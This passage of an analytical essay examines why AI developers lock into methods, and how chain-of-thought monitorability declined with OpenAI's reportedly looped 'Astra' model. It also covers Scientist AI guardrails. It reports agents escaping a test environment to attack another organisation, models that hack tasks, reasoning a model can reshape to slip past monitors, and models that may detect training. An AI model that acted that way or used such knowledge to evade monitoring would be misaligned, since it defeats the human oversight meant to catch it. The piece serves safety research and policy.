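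Liebowitz and Margolis reasoned that a better technology is a chance to make money. In Arthur's second example, whoever owned the second technology could pay the first adopter 6 units to choose it, pay each later one a little less, and stop after the twentieth. The owner would spend about 63 units in total and could recover them by charging later adopters more. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed to video recorders, where Sony's Beta format had a two-year start in the United States. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that could record for longer. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Beta there by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

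Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998), they report that August Dvorak himself supervised the navy study that people often cite as proof that his rival layout was better. Other studies found little or no advantage.

Puffert replies that suppliers and buyers usually cannot foresee how good each technology will become, so an industry can settle on one before anyone knows its real value. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this happens but do not call it a failure, and they take a similar view when arranging a switch would cost more than the switch would gain. The rarity of proven failures, as they define them, is therefore evidence that people have seldom passed up a clear profit, not that industries rarely end up with worse methods.

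That is less reassuring when the benefit is safety. People were willing to pay for longer recordings, so the makers of VHS could profit from offering them. Customers have less reason to pay for other people's safety, so a company that paid others to adopt a safer AI method might never get its money back. Liebowitz and Margolis also limit their argument to markets. They write that poor solutions "might have considerable permanence" where a state or an army controls the proceeds. Light water got its head start from the navy, so their argument only partly applies to it.

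Delay also makes a switch more expensive. If 100 people had already adopted the first technology in Arthur's second example, it would be worth 20 units to a newcomer. Supporters of the second technology would have to pay their first recruit 16 units and keep paying recruits through the fifty-fourth. The total would be about 435 units, seven times the cost of acting at the start.

### What ties AI developers to their methods

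Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that lock-in often results more from coordination, past spending and routine than from technical merit. In AI, the evidence of lock-in is strongest for chips and the software that runs them.

The title of Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) refers to cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the basic ideas behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time handled only a few operations at once, which made large networks impractical. The breakthrough came around 2012, when researchers trained large networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that do many simple calculations at once.

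Specialised chips can also hold back newer ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which ran poorly on chips optimised for other operations. Designing a new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars, so few companies will do it for an unproven idea.

Today's language models mostly use a design called the Transformer, which relies heavily on multiplying large grids of numbers, a task GPUs do very well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this fit attracted tools, benchmarks and investment, which made Transformers even more attractive, until their dominance could seem inevitable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect. There is better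 evidence that software is a barrier. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, considers it the largest practical obstacle to using chips other than GPUs, because the alternatives lack tools as mature as those of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips.

Skills also follow the dominant method. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) note that a dominant design shapes standards, teaching and research priorities. Engineers learn the methods employers use, and employers keep using those methods because engineers know them. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) includes training data, benchmarks and software for building AI agents in this feedback loop. Neither work estimates the cost of retraining people for another approach.

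Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They also cite a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that demand for data centre capacity could rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of the total. A company that has spent heavily on training and data centres needs products that earn the money back. But, as Puffert points out, old equipment by itself ties an industry to one approach only until it wears out. The effect lasts longer when new equipment has to work with the old, as trains have to fit the track.

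The case that investors' expectations help tie an industry to one approach is mostly theoretical. Arthur found that adopters who anticipate what others will choose can make lock-in worse. Similarly, investors who expect an approach to win will fund the companies that use it, which helps it win. Jedlička compares such effects to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. But most investors probably care little how a company trains its models as long as its products improve. If so, their expectations would tie developers to rapid progress rather than to any particular method.

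These forces do not all favour the same path. Pure language modelling and open-ended reinforcement learning can use the same Transformers on the same chips. A company that gave up open-ended reinforcement learning could keep its data centres and most of its software. It would lose its practice tasks and scoring programs, some of its staff's expertise, and above all the extra capability that customers pay for. The hardware lottery helps to explain why the industry builds large neural networks, but it explains little about how developers train them. It also does not protect readable reasoning, because models with recurrent depth can run on the same chips.

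AI itself may strengthen these ties. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that when scientists use AI mainly to work faster within existing approaches, those approaches become more productive and therefore harder to abandon. The same could happen in AI research. But AI could also weaken the ties, because a system that writes code well would make it cheaper to move software to a different chip or rebuild a company's tools for a different method.

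### How exceptions become routine

In Arthur's model, developers keep preferring the safer method even when they choose the other one, but real organisations can change their idea of what is safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they treat the breach as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to frontier developers.

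Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and the burden of proof had gradually shifted from managers, who once had to show that a flight was safe, to anyone urging caution, who now had to show that it was not. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

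Barkett and colleagues add two cases in which information or oversight failed. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so reports of them did not reach people who could have acted. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. None of the three disasters required anyone to want an unsafe outcome.

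Monitorability could decline through a series of steps that each look minor. Suppose a company will release a new model if reviewers can catch at least 95% as many of its problems as they could with the previous model. After ten models at that limit, reviewers would catch only about 60% as many problems as at the start, even though the company had followed its rule every time. A fixed minimum would prevent this, provided the company did not lower it whenever a model fell short.

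Barkett and colleagues see similar conditions at AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. They also cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's systems. For their argument, it matters whether a company changes its practice after such an event or accepts it as one more risk.

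Barkett and colleagues offer thin evidence that AI companies are already drifting. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends that way. They also claim that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted to those urging caution, but the sources they cite include *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model, and a book from 2014, neither of which can show what happens inside today's companies. They acknowledge that the signs they list would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and they propose a useful test to distinguish the two. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new findings about safety, and if they are drifting, the changes should follow their competitors' moves.

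### Which changes inertia prevents

*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, raises the question of why the energy industry ever changes if lock-in is so powerful. Solar power, for example, grew in a world built around fossil fuels. The question applies equally to AI, whose developers have replaced central parts of their methods several times.

Some of these changes happened very quickly. Hooker describes how Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with four GPUs and two ordinary cores. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and within a few years it had replaced earlier designs in most language research. Open-ended reinforcement learning spread among frontier developers within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Even GPUs may be losing their dominance.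 *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of eight hardware platforms, reports a growing willingness to bet on alternatives, although immature software still limits their use.

Each of these changes promised better performance or lower costs, and developers could keep much of what they already had. In the first Arthur example, a lead of 100 adopters is worth 50 units, so a new method that is 60 units better for its user wins immediately. A method that is 5 units worse loses even if nobody has a lead, so inertia does not explain its failure.

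Inertia can still block profitable changes. Suitable hardware for neural networks took more than two decades to arrive, and nobody can count the good ideas that researchers dropped because they ran badly on existing chips. Changes that overcame inertia are also easier to notice than those that didn't. Judging from past cases, industries seem to switch quickly when the gain is large and visible, but much less readily when someone has to spend years on a method before it shows its value.

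The remedy depends on why a safer method is behind. If it would catch up with practice, as the second technology does in Arthur's table, a government, a foundation or a patient company could pay for the early stages and then stop. If it would remain more expensive or less capable, something would have to offset that disadvantage for as long as developers used it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody can know how good electric cars would be if manufacturers had worked on them throughout the twentieth century. The same is true of pure language modelling, which has not had comparable effort since developers turned to reasoning models. But if Brandes was right that systems built this way would remain much weaker, temporary support would not be enough.

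## A recent case: giving up readable reasoning for performance

The written steps that made reasoning models more capable were also readable, so developers gained a safety advantage without giving up performance. Once a model can do more with less writing, better performance no longer brings more readable reasoning. This happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The company's chief scientist had helped write a warning about this possibility fourteen months earlier.

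### The warning of July 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described written reasoning as a unique but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper had about 40 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, who signed as individuals rather than for their employers. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

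Their main argument rests on how a Transformer works. While the model processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language. On easier tasks the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning but often does, a tendency that further training could remove.

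Readable reasoning has been useful in practice. In experiments, models that cheated on a task often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, can flag such passages before the first model acts.

Korbak and his co-authors also saw an advantage in the training method that Brandes feared. If a developer rewards only the final answer, nothing in training directly pushes the model to make its steps look good, so the steps can reveal intentions that the model would keep out of its answer. A pure language model that writes out steps on request is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless in those steps as in the rest of its text. Korbak and his co-authors still shared part of Brandes's worry that a model might drift away from readable English if developers kept scaling up training that rewards results.

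Korbak and colleagues named three other threats. Developers might grade the written steps directly, for example to make them shorter or more polite. The steps would then be a less faithful guide to how the model reached its answer. Grading only the answers could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the steps. Finally, new architectures might let a model do long reasoning without putting any of it into words.

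A developer could follow all of the paper's advice and still release a model whose reasoning was harder to read. The paper asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A company considering an architecture without readable reasoning might weigh whether to go ahead, and record its decision in the system card if it released the model. The paper did not ask anyone to rule out a method. It said that a big improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability, and warned that firm promises to preserve written reasoning could get in the way of better safety techniques.

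### How recurrent depth works

A model's depth is roughly the number of layers it can use in sequence before producing a token. Recurrent depth, also called looping, increases that number by running some layers more than once. If a 60-layer model runs its middle 20 layers four times, each token passes through 20 + (4 × 20) + 20 = 120 layers, although the model has no more weights.

Now suppose a problem requires 6,000 steps, each depending on the last, and each layer can do one step. The ordinary model needs 100 passes and the looped model needs 50, and each writes a token between passes. Real reasoning doesn't divide so neatly, but the example shows why a deeper model can write less.

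In this example, the layers do the same amount of work either way, but there are other gains. One is that an ordinary model would need about twice as many weights to reach a depth of 120, and so would take more memory to run. Another is that layers can pass on much more of an intermediate result than text can. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, whereas one layer passes thousands of numbers to the next.

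Developers have a clear commercial reason to want this. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) notes that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of frontier models.

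"Neuralese" is reasoning that a model carries out in its own internal numbers, which people cannot reliably read. A looped model need not reason entirely this way, because it still produces a token after every pass. The number of loops the developer allows therefore limits how long a line of reasoning can get before some of it appears as text. A model that passed its internal results straight from one pass to the next would have no such limit.

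### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved the model's performance but also made less of its thinking visible. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth.

Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. He thought moving away from readable reasoning was the wrong direction.

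Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. As evidence, he said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and he promised more details of Astra's design later.

OpenAI has confirmed that it limited Astra's depth and that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company called this second change unintentional and disputed The Information's account. OpenAI has been less clear about whether Astra uses recurrence. Pachocki's post did not deny it, as Hashim points out. Pachocki and several colleagues also said, according to Kahn, that they had limited the looping so that the reasoning would stay legible, which amounts to admitting some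 use of it. But *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post from 5 December, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped Transformer.

Pachocki's figure is somewhat reassuring because, if it is right, Astra cannot carry out very long chains of dependent steps without writing anything down. But the figure compares Astra with a model from three years earlier and doesn't show how much the design changed from GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, the increase in depth from Sol to Astra could be more than twofold. Depth limits only how many steps a model can take in a row, and a better-trained model may do more with each step. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure without access to the design.

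The decline in monitorability is much better established, because OpenAI reported it in Astra's system card. Astra did worse than earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests, which measure how often a monitor that sees only the chain of thought catches misbehaviour. This was true even when nobody had told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. High controllability is a concern for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for other purposes.

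When OpenAI monitors Astra in use, it checks the model's actions and their results as well as its chain of thought. Company researchers said that this monitoring still worked reliably, but the system card warns that if future generations showed similar declines, OpenAI would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Is the design to blame?

Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, improved pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write nothing down. He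 did not mention architecture. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 warning, was working at OpenAI by then, and the company dismissed him the following month. He also attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence.

Raschka (2026), an independent machine-learning author, reached a similar conclusion in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, which examined whether looping explained the change. He thinks a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less often. In the GPT-5.6 family, the Luna model needs 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable. He accepts that Astra became harder to monitor but sees no evidence that looping was responsible.

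Raschka's explanation accounts well for shorter reasoning, but something other than length also changed. Astra's controllability score is almost four times Sol's even when the chains compared are of similar length.

OpenAI studied the causes more directly in November, in a paper with Pachocki among its senior authors. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought. A rise in either is a warning sign that the model may be harder to monitor.

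| Change in how developers build the model | Effect that the study found |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | More ability without written reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | More ability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over written reasoning |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over written reasoning |

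The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining is designed to lower the sum of −log p, which also lowers perplexity. If lower perplexity makes a model better at reasoning without writing, then improving pretraining in the usual way also weakens one of the reasons written reasoning is informative. draganover gathered further evidence for this link and called on all frontier developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what those models can do without a chain of thought.

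Wang and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. They acknowledged that their two measures are imperfect, since a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that could disguise its reasoning may never do so. OpenAI also has an interest in attributing the decline to general progress rather than to its own choice. But the finding on architecture goes against that interest and makes recurrent depth harder to dismiss as a cause. The finding doesn't establish how much recurrence contributed in Astra, where OpenAI says it used the technique sparingly.

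These results bear on the older argument between Brandes and the unnamed researcher who preferred small models that write out their steps. The effect of pretraining supports the researcher, because a stronger text model does more of its work without writing it down. Pure language modelling would therefore not keep reasoning readable if developers kept improving the models. The effect of reinforcement learning supports Brandes. In March 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and found that more reinforcement learning reduced the models' control over it. Eight months later, the company had evidence that such training can have the opposite effect.

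### What the warning achieved

OpenAI acted on much of the advice in the 2025 paper. In December 2025, its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests like those recommended in that paper. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper on the same work, reports that reading chains of thought caught more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI then published unfavourable results for its own flagship model. Without those tests, the public argument about Astra would have rested mainly on an anonymous source.

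OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models that it later released, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy of trying to avoid the practice, which dates back to its first reasoning model, o1-preview. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly so that there would be no pressure to make it presentable, and only secondarily to stop rivals from training on it.

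The advice had less visible influence on the most important decision, which was whether to release Astra. OpenAI knew that monitorability had fallen and released the model anyway. It argued in the system card that the main protection in a public release is the model's own alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer, and Pachocki called Astra significantly better aligned than Sol. The 2025 paper allowed this kind of trade-off. But some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment came from reading its chain of thought, so a loss of monitorability also makes the alignment harder to verify.

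The public learned of the architecture from a leak. The paper had suggested recording such decisions in the system card, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that in Europe, under a code of practice, the requested reports on monitorability are filed with regulators. The warning may have led OpenAI to use fewer loops than it otherwise would have. Pachocki's emphasis on limited depth fits that explanation, but it would also fit an ordinary engineering decision that more loops weren't worth adding.

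Adler's talk of a red line suggests a firmer agreement than developers made. The 2025 paper endorsed readable reasoning as valuable, but it set no minimum level and left each company to judge its own case. When a case arose, two of the paper's authors disagreed sharply over whether a small amount of recurrence was acceptable.

### What OpenAI gained, and who might follow

Astra is clearly better than Sol, but how much better varies widely between tests. Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, while Sol scored 7.8%. On indexes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combine many kinds of task, Astra was among the leading models but not far ahead.

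These scores don't show how much recurrent depth helped, because the two models also differ in their pretraining and reinforcement learning. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and compare their performance, running costs and monitorability. The difference in performance and running costs would be the safety tax, meaning what a developer gives up by choosing the more readable design. If it is small, OpenAI gave up some readability for little gain, and rivals could keep theirs without falling far behind. If it is large, it will be much harder to keep persuading developers to hold back.

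Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Hashim describes a similar view, that developers should never sacrifice monitorability for performance, even slightly. The problem resembles that of judging each model against the last one. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth protects readable reasoning only if the next model keeps to it too.

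The basic idea of looping is available to any developer. Raschka traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2018, not to OpenAI, and also discusses ByteDance's Ouro, Google's Mixture-of-Recursions and a small open-weight model called Nanbeige4.2-3B. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI's main rivals have adopted looping, because companies rarely describe the architecture of their best models. Developers also differ in how they handle the other threats. Many companies that release open-weight models don't say how much their training puts pressure on written reasoning, and the Chinese developer MiniMax has said that it trained on that reasoning directly.

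Pachocki said he wanted to avoid a race into unmonitorability set off by confused reporting. The concern makes sense in a stag hunt, because a company that wrongly believes OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning has less reason to protect its own. But OpenAI made that mistake more likely by keeping the design secret. Rivals that want to know whether OpenAI is holding back have to rely on leaks and a single comparison with GPT-4.

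### Could readable reasoning have lasted?

Even if OpenAI had used no recurrence, better pretraining would probably have made Astra harder to monitor than Sol, and competition gives every developer a reason to improve pretraining. Monitorability also seems to be declining outside OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute predicted in May 2026 that AI systems would become harder to oversee unless someone intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models showed many of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

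Even if models' reasoning would become less readable anyway, delaying the decline gives researchers more time to develop other ways of monitoring models. They can also use the steps that remain readable to help check whether the new methods work. This is a reason to avoid architectures that speed up the decline, even if they account for only a small part of it.

Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra training stage that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its eventual output in its chain of thought. This stage restored much of what monitors could learn from models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or put it under direct pressure from a monitor. It also improved ordinary models on three benchmarks, which suggests that developers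 could use it routinely as well as for repair.

Extra training can teach a model to write down more than it needs to, but it cannot restore the need to write, on which the main argument of the 2025 paper rested. The chain of thought would then be informative only because of a trained habit, and a developer would have to keep checking that later training had not weakened it. Pachocki hopes to combine better chains of thought with monitors that read a model's internal activity, and he also wants shared safety standards for continued development. He expects AI progress to depend more and more on how far developers can trust their monitoring. That would give companies a commercial reason to invest in monitoring, provided they wait when they do not trust it enough.

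## Building a safer method that can compete

A frontier developer that stops trusting its models can wait, but waiting is expensive if it has nothing else to sell. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that safety researchers should develop a different kind of AI technology for the leading companies to switch to. A company with an alternative would have less to lose by taking signs of misalignment seriously.

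Suppose a company's present method might end in an accident costing it 1,000. If dropping the method means losing 400 worth of business, the company should drop it only when it thinks the probability of an accident is above 40%. If a safe replacement would cost only 50, it should switch when that probability is above 5%. A warning sign too weak to persuade the company to drop the method without a replacement could therefore be enough to persuade it to switch. People may also find it easier to believe bad news about a method when they can do without it.

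Demski suggested starting from public demonstrations of unsafe behaviour in existing models. Researchers would build a system that does better on several of them, without designing it to pass those particular tests. He wanted people to try everything from small changes in existing systems to entirely new theories, and to set priorities partly by how much time is left.

### How the safety tax changes over time

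The 50 in this example is a safety tax. A company will switch to a safer method voluntarily only if the tax is smaller than what it gains from greater safety. The tax can grow or shrink. Suppose the leading method brings in 100 this year and its revenue doubles every year. The table shows the share of each year's revenue that a company would give up by using a safer method.

| Drawback of the safer method | This year | After one year | After two years | After four years |
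|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs an extra 50 every year | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| Always runs six months behind | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Starts level, but revenue grows by only 50% a year | 0% | 25% | 44% | 68% |

A fixed cost soon matters little to a fast-growing company. A delay takes a constant share of revenue in this example, but it could cost far more in a market where the first company to reach a new level of capability wins most of the customers. The widening gap is the easiest to underestimate, because it costs companies nothing when they are deciding whether to switch but most of their revenue later on. Brandes expected pure language modelling to fall behind in this way. A few years of subsidy can cover a fixed cost until it no longer matters, but can't make up for a gap that keeps growing.

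### Many calls to a plain language model

The systems Brandes favoured are the easiest to build. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a forum post about their risks, uses the term "scaffold" for the software that chains calls to the model. To write a market report, for example, the scaffold might prompt the model for a list of questions, search the web for each one, have the model summarise the results, and then prompt it to write a draft and list the draft's errors.

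Brandes acknowledged in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* that such systems would still pose significant dangers. He told a critic in the comments that he was not defending the invention of language models. Since they already existed, he thought sticking with pure ones might be the safest way to reach human-level AI.

Programmers had working chains of plain models by the spring of 2023, including AutoGPT, which broke a user's goal into subtasks and worked through them. Chaining adds capability. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% when a program showed it the relevant files, and 12.5% when a scaffold called SWE-agent let it search, edit and test the code. Open-ended reinforcement learning seems to have added more. On a checked subset of the same problems, OpenAI reported 33% for GPT-4o with the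 best public scaffold in August 2024, and 72% for its reasoning model o3 that December. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the result gave developers little reason to keep investing in chains of plain models.

Errors accumulate in long chains of calls. If each call is right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 calls succeeds only 37% of the time. The program can check each step, but every check is another call, and *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* points out that calls to the best models take appreciable time and money. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks can teach a model to notice and fix its own mistakes.

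Turning a chain into an agent takes very little work. A commenter on *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* observed that GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, whereas one developer can write the script that joins its calls together. Even so, most of the agency came from the script. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the result a language agent. It can work autonomously towards goals that people have written in ordinary language, which remain stored as readable text.

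Composition can therefore still produce agents, but people can read the agents' goals and plans. That advantage weakens if a company trains the underlying model on the results of the whole chain, as developers of reasoning models and agents now do. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same to a model whose weights are public.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to replace the language model. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, he began this work in the spring of 2024, after big technology companies had ignored an open letter he signed calling for a six-month pause. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and hopes to increase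 intelligence while limiting the other two.

The central component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement y is true in a context x. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ stands for the probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n examples. These are the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same starting point and the same data.

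LawZero would first rewrite most of the data so that a claim X becomes "this source wrote X". The Predictor would then have to judge separately whether X is true. Suppose X initially has a 50% chance of being true, and a newspaper is twice as likely to print X if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 67%, and a second, independent report raises it to 80%. If the second newspaper copied the first, the probability should stay at 67%. A model trained only to continue text is rewarded for distinguishing independent reports from copied ones only when this helps it predict what people will write.

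LawZero also restricts the feedback that training can use. Training must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people see its answers, a rule that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls consequence invariance. A system rewarded for correctly forecasting whether a bank will fail could earn that reward by forecasting failure so confidently that customers panic and withdraw their money, making the bank fail. A system trained only on a fixed set of past records gets no reward for causing a panic, although it can still predict that its forecast would cause one.

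*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal by Bengio and twelve co-authors, suggested using Scientist AI to design informative experiments and to serve as a guardrail for AI agents. The guardrail compares the log-odds of a harmful event, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without a proposed action, and blocks the action if the difference reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an action that raised the risk from 1% to 3%, a difference of 1.1, and allow one that raised it from 1% to 1.4%, a difference of 0.34. But ten actions that each added 0.34 would raise the risk from 1% to 23%. Bengio and his co-authors recognise this and say that a real deployment would also have to limit the total increase.

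Their main theorem addresses the possibility that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they meet the training objective, and prove that at every stage of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if such a C is assumed to exist. The difficult part is showing that C × R is small, for which they give plausible arguments but no proof.

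To illustrate why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users before serious harm followed. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor with a blind spot for one kind of manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes, so the share could be much closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute C or R in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but not prove that it is small enough.

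So far LawZero has published theory and some supporting experiments, but no working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In one experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, and the models could identify the affected sentence. Some training methods use similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training. This is another reason to want a method that works even if a model can detect training, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

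Money is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026, press release). The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). This is still modest beside the billions of US dollars that leading AI developers spend each year on research and training.

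No working version of Scientist AI exists, so nobody can compare its performance with that of today's frontier models. As a guardrail, it would not need to do an agent's work, but it would still slow responses, use extra computing and raise false alarms. If it wrongly blocked one harmless action in a thousand, it would interrupt about 18% of tasks that take 200 actions.

Anyone in full control of the Predictor could easily turn it into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that they could do this by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. A program could then keep asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal, and carry out the answer. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out such uses or cover deliberate misuse. They want any agency to be in separate software that people can audit, with the guardrail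 checking what it does. That could work while LawZero or another trusted organisation runs the system, but someone with their own copy could leave out the guardrail.

### Smaller changes to present training

Demski also proposed changes that would leave most of the current technology in place. He wanted developers to stop directly reinforcing long chains of activity and to find other ways to get similar benefits. He preferred products that help people get their own thoughts onto the screen, something like a very advanced autocomplete, over chatbots that act as separate people.

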